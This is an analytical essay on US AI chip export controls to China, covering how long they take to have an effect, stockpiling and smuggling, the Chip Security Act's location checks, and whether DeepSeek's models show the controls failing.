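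Export controls are the hardest case for this reply. A year's notice would encourage a chip factory to invest, but it would also let Chinese buyers stockpile in the meantime, so BIS prefers interim rules and letters, which are faster but less predictable. Triolo recommends regular updates to the thresholds and a permanent process for technical advice. The technical advice carries little risk, and BIS could also publish the features it is watching and its reasons for each change. Updating the thresholds on a fixed calendar is riskier, because buyers would learn when to place their largest orders.

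## Estimating how long a hardware control takes to have an effect

The effect lag of a control is the time between its start and a measurable change in whatever the government wanted to change. Buyers lengthen the lag when they stock up before the control begins, but it has other causes too. BIS wanted to limit the AI systems that China could build and run. It could stop a shipment of chips in a day, but Chinese companies went on using the chips they already had.

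Several things delay the effect of a hardware control. Buyers stock up on chips before the rule starts, and suppliers may still deliver earlier orders afterwards. The chips and machines already in use then last for years. The restricted side's chips fall behind in quality only when its rivals get a new generation, and those rivals need time to turn the new chips into a better model.

### Heim and Huang's argument

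In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, many people took it as proof that the chip controls had failed. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang replied in ChinaTalk that it was too early to tell. They argued that the first real restrictions came in October 2023, because the 2022 limits had not covered Nvidia's H800 chip. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to have an effect when Chinese companies needed to upgrade or expand their data centres.

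The argument depends on how many chips a leading model needs. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and no realistic control would leave a large Chinese company without 2,000 good chips. If the next generation of models needed 100,000, the controls would make training them much harder. Heim and Huang thought the controls would affect the wider industry even if models did not grow that much. AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on running models, so a company short of chips can serve fewer customers and generate less of the synthetic text that developers use to train later models.

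DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies needed four times as much computing power to get comparable results. This is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it seems, because Liang was describing less efficient training methods and use of data. His remark that the company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips" is more direct evidence. A buyer notices a shortage long before outsiders can see its effect on the buyer's models.

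Heim and Huang explain what would cause the controls to have an effect, but they don't say when it would happen. Without a date, a supporter could claim indefinitely that the controls had not had time to work. Estimating a date requires a rough figure for the length of each part of the lag.

### Buying ahead and orders in delivery

The more warning buyers get of a control, the more they can stockpile before it takes effect. CSIS had noticed Chinese factories buying unusual amounts of equipment before October 2022. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they expected American restrictions, which BIS announced that December. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for some 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C AI chips.

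Huawei also needed dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million of them from TSMC. Rules from 2020 barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, so these dies count as leakage (controlled goods that still reach the restricted party). They delay the effect of the controls just as a legal stockpile would.

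Each Ascend 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of memory. Two million dies would make a million chips and use 8 million of the 13 million stacks, leaving enough memory for another 625,000 chips with dies from Chinese factories. If Huawei made 800,000 of these chips a year, its memory would last about two years, provided that it could get enough dies. This estimate is rough, because both starting figures are uncertain and manufacturers ruin some parts during assembly.

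Undelivered orders are easier for a government to stop. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of them for delivery in 2024. After BIS's letter to Nvidia that October, the 2024 deliveries needed licences that BIS would usually refuse. A government can therefore almost eliminate this part of the lag, although the seller loses the orders.

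### The working life of the installed stock

Large data-centre companies generally assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. A chip that a Chinese company bought in 2023 could still be working in 2028, so for the first few years a control slows the growth of the buyer's compute but does not reduce the compute it already has.

Chipmaking machines last much longer. ASML says that about 95% of the lithography systems it sold over the past 30 years are still in use. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was already selling chips with 7-nanometre features, fine enough for AI chips, before October 2022. In 2023 it made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that SMIC had made the processor with American machines, built by Applied Materials and Lam Research, that it had acquired before the 2022 rule.

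Officials can do more about machines than about chips that are already in use. A running chip needs little from its maker, but a lithography machine needs spare parts and skilled engineers. The 2022 rule barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence. This may have made SMIC's existing machines less productive, which a ban on new machines alone would not have done.

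### New chips and new models

A restricted buyer starts with the same kind of chip as everyone else and at first can fall behind only in quantity. It falls behind in quality when the next generation arrives. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and began shipping the next generation, Blackwell, in late 2024. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's total processing performance (TPP), and Blackwell chips have more than twice the H100's. The gap therefore grows in jumps about two years apart, and a control has an effect sooner if it starts just before a new generation ships. BIS timed its 2022 rule well in this respect, as the H100 was only beginning to ship, but lost the advantage because the rule still allowed Nvidia to sell China the H800, a modified H100.

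Developers then need time to turn chips into a model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the H800 became illegal to sell to China without a licence. The main training run took less than two months. Companies spend much of the remaining time installing chips, running smaller experiments and preparing the finished model for release. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. A year from new chips to a new model seems a reasonable allowance, though two cases are too few for a reliable average.

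These parts overlap, so adding them all up overstates the lag. Suppose a stockpile lasts 12 months and late deliveries add three more. The next chip generation arrives 18 months after the control starts, and the unrestricted side then needs six months to install the new chips in large numbers and nine months to train and release a model. These add up to 48 months, but the stockpile and late deliveries run out before the new chips arrive, so the first model that reflects the control appears after 18 + 6 + 9 = 33 months. A stockpile that lasted 18 months would still add nothing to the lag, but one that lasted three years might hide the effect for longer.

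### A worked example

The size of the effect matters as well as its timing. Suppose two sides each start with 100 units of compute. One doubles its compute every year, while the other is under a control and adds 30 units a year. After three years they have 800 and 190 units, a ratio of 4.2.

If the restricted side stockpiles S extra units first and then adds a units a year, the ratio after t years is:

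100 × 2^t ÷ (100 + S + a × t)

| What the restricted side does | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 30 a year | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Stockpiles 100, then adds 30 a year | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Adds 10 a year | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Adds 60 a year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Adds 100 a year | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The stockpile gives the restricted side about a year, so the ratio reaches 1.5 after two years instead of one. The restricted side is ahead during the first year, and an official who looked only at the total might conclude that the control had backfired. The benefit then shrinks, because the stockpile is fixed while the other side keeps doubling. The stockpile delays a ratio of 2.5 by about ten months and a ratio of 4.2 by less than nine.

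Old chips also wear out. If the restricted side lost 20 of its original units each year while adding 30 new ones, it would gain only 10 a year, and the ratio would reach 6.2 after three years.

The 30 units a year stand for everything the restricted side can still get, including chips that fall below the limits, smuggled chips and chips from its own factories. If smuggling or domestic production raises the figure to 60, the ratio after three years falls from 4.2 to 2.9. If enforcement cuts it to 10, the ratio rises to 6.2. Even at 100 a year, which matches the other side's growth in the first year, the ratio reaches 2.0 after three years.

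Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, notes that such estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators found 50,000 chips, for instance, the total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected and 500,000 if 90% did. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

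The ratio measures the two sides' compute, not what they can do with it. A side with a quarter of the compute can match some of the other side's models, especially older ones, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Heim and Huang add that efficient methods help both sides, since a company with more chips can use the same methods to train a stronger model.

### The contest with substitution

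The example assumes that the restricted side adds the same amount every year, but a control gives it a strong reason to build more of its own supply. If those additions double each year instead, from 30 to 60 and then 120, the ratio never passes 3.3. If they triple each year, the restricted side eventually overtakes the other:

| Restricted side's additions triple yearly from 30 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
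|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stockpile | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Stockpile of 100 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose that without the control both sides would have doubled their compute every year, keeping the ratio between them at 1. With no stockpile, the control puts the unrestricted side ahead for four years and behind in the fifth. The stockpile removes that advantage in the first year and reduces it in the next three. A control helps only if it takes effect before the other side has built its own supply, so in this example it helps only in years two to four.

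The value of the control therefore depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for the difference in compute to matter most. If that happens in year three, the unrestricted side has 1.4 times as much compute as its rival, even after the stockpile. If it happens in year one or year five, the control has made things slightly worse. If all five years are equally likely, the control has a three-in-five chance of helping. People who agree about chips and smuggling can still disagree about the controls because they expect powerful AI at different times.

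This calculation attributes all of the restricted side's new production to the control, which probably overstates the control's effect. China set targets for making more of its own chips in 2015, well before the AI chip controls. If Chinese production would have grown just as fast without the control, China would have had those chips as well as Nvidia's, and the control would still be reducing China's total in year five. The control is counterproductive in the later years only if it adds more chips to domestic production than it blocks from import. It seems very likely to add some, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia are more willing to buy from Huawei, but it is much harder to say whether it adds that many.

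Restrictions on chipmaking machines can hold back this growth. They take longer to have an effect than restrictions on chips, since factories keep their old machines and need years to build new production lines, but they matter most in the later years, when domestic substitutes would otherwise catch up. This is a good reason to use both and to restrict machines early, because by the time domestic chips are competitive, the factories will already have the machines.

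Heim and Huang conclude that controls "buy valuable time" but cannot stop AI abilities from spreading. They want governments to use that time to prepare defences against harmful uses of AI.

### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

A ban on sales covers every new shipment from the day it starts. A rule that requires a new feature in each chip takes longer to have an effect, because companies must first develop the feature and chips already sold will not have it. The proposed Chip Security Act, for example, would require companies to have a way to check whether the AI chips they export have gone somewhere they should not.

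Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In July 2026, leaders in Congress moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Act among the defence bill's contents. The House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than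 half a century. On 9 December the Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law.

The three measures would take effect at very different speeds. The bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. The ban could affect new purchases at once. The MATCH Act, which would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, would have its effect over years. The location checks would not begin until officials had written a rule.

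The deadline for that rule became longer as the bill moved through Congress. The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. By August 2025, a version in the US House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), from June, kept the one-year deadline and added earlier steps. The last column gives the latest possible dates if the final law keeps the June schedule and the president signs it in December 2026.

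| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on which checks to use | None | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | None | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Checks required on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First study of better checks | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Better checks required | Within 2 years of the study | Within 2 years of the study, if Commerce chooses | December 2030 |

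Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the better checks might not arrive until about four years after the law passes, up from three in the original bill. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post "not deeply researched", but the texts of the bills confirm the comparison. Rehman also objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

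The bill also became weaker in ways that the dates do not show. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required companies to tell BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June amendment, the rule only "may include" such a requirement, and if it doesn't, BIS might never hear about a failed check.

### The dispute over feasibility

Most of the debate concerns checks that work by timing. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server there over fibre. A smuggler can make the reply slower but not faster, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot easily pass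 for one in Singapore unless someone copies the secret key it uses to identify itself.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, nonetheless states as fact that Nvidia agrees it can do this. The centre's better evidence is the working prototypes that it says already run on Nvidia chips.

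Nvidia also sells a tool close to the required feature. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence shows that location reporting is possible, but it does not show that the reporting is secure, because smugglers have a reason to deceive the tool that customers who choose to monitor their own chips do not.

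Researchers disagree about the cost of verifying where AI chips are. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think tank proposal, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any of them. But they also think the checks have serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected. The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can say how much smuggling they would deter.

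Opponents also object for reasons that do not depend on whether the checks work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit how companies build, install and move chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia fears losing the trust of foreign customers, who may suspect that a chip that reports its location can do other things too. The June amendment partly addresses this concern, since it does not direct officials to require a kill switch or anything else that might stop a chip from working.

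The industry's claim that the checks may be impossible looks weak now. Its request for a technical review before any requirement was more reasonable, and the June amendment largely meets it by putting a report and a proposed rule first. CSET similarly recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. These steps take time, but a hurried rule could commit companies to a check that smugglers soon learn to defeat.

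### Chips already sold without the checks

The June amendment should shorten the lag considerably because it does not direct officials to require physical changes to chips. Companies take years to design a new chip, but they can add software to one they already make. They could also offer the software for chips they sold earlier, and honest owners might install it, though smugglers would not.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its current owner would not need the checks. The amendment lets officials verify the location of chips that companies have already exported, but the officials would have to find out where to look. The 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025 would be almost entirely out of reach.

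The checks spread faster when the number of AI chips abroad grows faster. If that number grows by a factor of g each year and no chips wear out, the share with checks after t years is 1 − g^(−t). If the number doubles every year, half the chips have checks after one year and three quarters after two. If it grows by 30% a year, the shares are 23% and 41%.

But a late start leaves more chips without checks when the number of chips abroad is growing. Moving the deadline from 180 days to a year gives exporters about six more months to ship chips without checks. If the number of chips abroad doubles every year, it grows by about 41% in that time, and all of the added chips can lack checks. If the requirement starts in December 2027 and growth continues at the same rate, half the chips abroad would still lack checks in December 2028, two years after the law passed.

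## Telling a slow effect from a failed rule

A control that needs more time and a control that will never work can look the same for years. Officials faced this problem in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. Within a week, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT's and the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 3% in a day. On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Heim and Huang's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* answered similar claims by arguing that it was too early to call the controls ineffective. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen next.

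### DeepSeek's chips and training cost

Much of the alarm came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. That figure is for V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Turning V3 into R1 added little to that cost. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. That comes to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same price.

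The reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, 10% below the reported figure. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can check its size, but not how much data it was trained on.

The cost in DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial runs, and Heim and Huang add that it leaves out staff, data and infrastructure. They say that DeepSeek ran a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had 50,000 H800s. If it did have that many H800s, training V3 used about 4% of them for two months. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of all the compute that goes into a model. On that basis, V3 would have needed at least $28 million of chip time.

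V3's efficiency is much less surprising when compared with GPT-4 than with Meta's Llama 3.1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1, which took 11 times as many chip-hours on better chips and performed no better. But RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, so the trend predicts a saving of 2^(21/8), or about 6.2 times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and V3 took 3.4 × 10^24, which is also a ratio of 6.2. A later version of V3 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of model ability, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but it was not so far ahead that only the controls could explain it.

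### Four explanations and their predictions

The first explanation is delay. Heim and Huang argued that the controls need time to work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that building one impressive model takes far less compute than serving billions of people, so if delay is the explanation, Chinese companies should run short of chips for their users before their models fall behind.

A second possibility is leakage. In the RAND commentary, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim blamed DeepSeek's success on gaps in the controls, including the H800, smuggling, poor oversight of chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and slow updates that gave buyers time to stockpile. A rule that leaks needs better enforcement, and waiting longer will not fix it.

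Or China may be replacing what it cannot buy. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls "supercharged" a decades-old drive for self-sufficiency. Such substitution would weaken a control over time.

Finally, the controls may rest on a wrong assumption, shared by American companies and officials, that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute. Brookings argued that having plenty of chips made American companies less careful with them, while Chinese engineers who were short of chips found ways to need fewer. Lin and Heim replied that American companies pursue efficiency too, that researchers need chips to test new methods, and that start-ups would lead the field if scarcity really helped. The comparison with start-ups is weak because they also lack money and staff, but the point about testing is stronger, since DeepSeek developed its efficient methods with thousands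 of good chips.

| Explanation | Chips | Service to users | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The American lead in compute keeps growing | Chinese companies run short early | China falls behind later |
| Leakage | Restricted chips keep turning up in China | Shortages get worse when enforcement improves | The gap depends on enforcement |
| Substitution | Chinese output rises fast enough to narrow the lead | Companies move their services to Chinese chips | China falls behind, then recovers |
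| Wrong premise | The American lead may grow | Shortages may occur | Models stay close however wide the chip gap grows |

More than one explanation can be true. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) found that restrictions on chipmaking machines had significantly slowed Chinese chip production, but that restrictions on chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models.

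DeepSeek's R1 did not show whether the US chip export controls were slow to take effect or had failed. A strong Chinese model in January 2025 is consistent with delayed effects, with chips leaking past the controls, and with the controls resting on a wrong premise. Because R1 was trained on Nvidia chips, it is also not evidence that China had replaced them with its own.

### Chinese and American chip output

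Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. By number of chips, Huawei is catching up, and would make about a quarter as many as Nvidia in 2026. But Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Epoch AI also measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of calculation. By that measure, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

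Part of Huawei's output also depends on foreign memory:

| Huawei chips in 2026 (estimate) | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, as do two thirds of those with HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Substitution could matter more after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

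Other figures make substitution look more advanced. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, but that share can rise just because imports fall. A country that makes 10 chips and imports 90 is 10% self-sufficient. If a control then cuts imports to 15, self-sufficiency rises to 40% with no increase in domestic production. Imports may also fall because Beijing has discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

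Data centres are easier to observe than factories. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Despite this fast growth, Epoch AI put the site, one of China's largest, at only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expected Horinger to pass 100,000 H100-equivalents, the scale that worried Heim and Huang, only in late December 2026, and to reach 141,000 in early 2028.

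So far the American lead in chips is growing, as the delay explanation predicts. Chinese production is rising quickly from a low base, but not fast enough to narrow the lead before 2028 unless Epoch AI's estimates are badly wrong. They could be, since even the starting figures are uncertain. The US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

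### Smuggled and rented compute

Huawei's purchases of dies from TSMC are the largest known case of leakage. In July 2025 AI Frontiers described these illegal purchases as a bigger source of chips for Huawei than Chinese factories were. Many of the 910C chips counted in estimates of Chinese output therefore contain dies made in Taiwan, so some apparent substitution is actually leakage.

Cases involving finished Nvidia chips are more numerous but usually much smaller. The newsletter AI Central lists three American smuggling prosecutions in March 2026. Prosecutions are a poor measure of leakage, because their number rises both when smugglers ship more and when investigators get better at catching them. The estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is more useful but much less certain. If those chips were on average as fast as an H100, they would equal about half of Huawei's 2026 output.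 A leak of that size would matter a lot to China's developers, though it is only about 2% of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was legal until BIS moved to restrict it in November 2026. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot is right, rented chips have hidden much of the effect of the controls. A company might exaggerate its difficulties to get a softer rule, but officials can check the forecast against Moonshot's next releases.

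The controls still have some value despite leakage on this scale. A source in The Cipher Brief argues that they work even with smuggling because they make Chinese AI development considerably more expensive. This is plausible, since smugglers charge for their risk and buyers cannot count on repairs or a steady supply.

### Service limits and DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

The shortage in serving users appeared early, when DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses its models, after R1's release. AI Frontiers presumes that DeepSeek did not have enough chips to meet demand. But it also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in badly managed data centres owned by state companies. DeepSeek may have lacked chips partly because other Chinese buyers had wasted theirs.

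By late 2026 Huawei had relieved some of this shortage. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model was handling substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. In a two-hour sample from DeepSeek, users typically waited about 0.3 seconds for an answer to begin, then received about 138 tokens per second. The system had already processed most of the input before, which made the work easier, but the service was usable.

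In a leaked transcript examined by Cunningham, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4 Flash, a small model, but only 3.1–4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro. Demand was roughly 3–10 trillion, so DeepSeek could serve all its users with the small model but perhaps not with the large one. Such a shortage is easy to miss because the company stays online and its customers get a weaker model. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, also say that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, though they expect it to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

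Prices also suggest a shortage. The Chinese news site Huxiu's article *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) uses results from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.AI, cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. Expensive compute is one possible reason, but a model can also cost more because it writes longer answers.

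Substitution has gone less far in training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 is worth three to five Huawei chips for running models but eight to ten for training the most advanced models. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since trained a large model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It performs close to the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. Chinese chips can therefore support a very large training run, but nobody has yet used them alone to train a leading model.

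### The gap between the best models

The wrong-premise explanation fit the evidence well until mid-2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said the gap had "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%.

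Huxiu reports that no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been only four points.

Some of this change comes from the test. A new version gives 60% of the weight to private questions, which developers cannot train their models to answer, and more weight to long, complex tasks. These changes may have exposed a weakness that Chinese models already had. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in a little over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. That growth is harder to attribute to the test, though a month is a short time and one strong Chinese release could reverse much of it.

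The timing fits the delay explanation fairly well. If developers need about 15 months to turn new chips into a model, the effect of Nvidia's Blackwell generation should have started to appear in early 2026. But the gap seemed to narrow in the first half of the year, which fits this explanation less well. The November rule on rented chips came too late to explain the December scores, because companies take months to train a model.

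Chinese developers have also lagged less than one would expect from their compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 16 times as many. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute should take 32 months to catch up. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

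Brookings would attribute this to scarcity making companies more efficient. Another likely cause is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. A company that learns from a rival's model gets some of the benefit of the rival's chips. Its models can stay close to the rival's even if compute matters as much as American officials assumed, but only while it can still use the rival's output. Distillation therefore weakens the best evidence that the officials' assumption was wrong.

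Comparisons of public models also exclude unreleased work. Heim and Huang note that American companies hold back some of their best work while Chinese companies publish more of theirs, so the true gap may be wider than any of these figures.

### What would have happened without the controls

To judge what the controls have achieved, officials need to compare China's actual progress with the progress it would have made without them. Nobody can observe the latter, so even perfect figures for chips and models would not show the controls' effect. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. The controls have added seven months to the American lead if the models would otherwise have been level, but have shortened it by three months if Chinese engineers would have had less reason to save compute and so would have been ten months behind.

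AI Frontiers makes the comparison for chipmaking. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced kind, in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale under American pressure. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would then probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The sale was blocked, but the rest is an informed guess about several years of investment. The Netherlands also blocked the sale three years before the October 2022 rule, so the effect should not be attributed to that rule.

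Claims that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency have the same difficulty. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, points out that the Communist Party's policy of self-reliance is older than the chip rules. Some substitution would therefore have happened anyway, but the policy's age does not show how much.

Officials can better estimate a rule's effect by comparing companies that it affects differently. The November 2026 rule should hurt companies that rent chips abroad more than those that own chips in China. Suppose both groups used to release a major model every six months. A year later, the first group takes 11 months and the second takes eight. The second group's two extra months presumably have other causes, so the rule accounts for about three of the first group's five extra months.

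American companies started blocking distillation more aggressively at about the same time, so other causes matter in this case. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the chip curbs and the blocking. The comparison works only if the blocking affects both groups equally, and with so few companies, one unusual release could change the result. The comparison would still be better evidence than the national average.

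### Indicators to fix in advance

An official who believes a rule's effect is merely delayed can explain a small gap as too early to judge and a large one as success. To avoid this, an agency could write down what it expects before the results arrive. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the effect is delayed and that the rule's premise is wrong. The official puts the chance that Chinese models will be more than 12 months behind by the end of 2027 at 70% if the effect is delayed and 20% if the premise is wrong. If the gap does exceed 12 months, the probability of delay rises from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. Measuring the gap is useful only if at least one of these results would change the official's mind.

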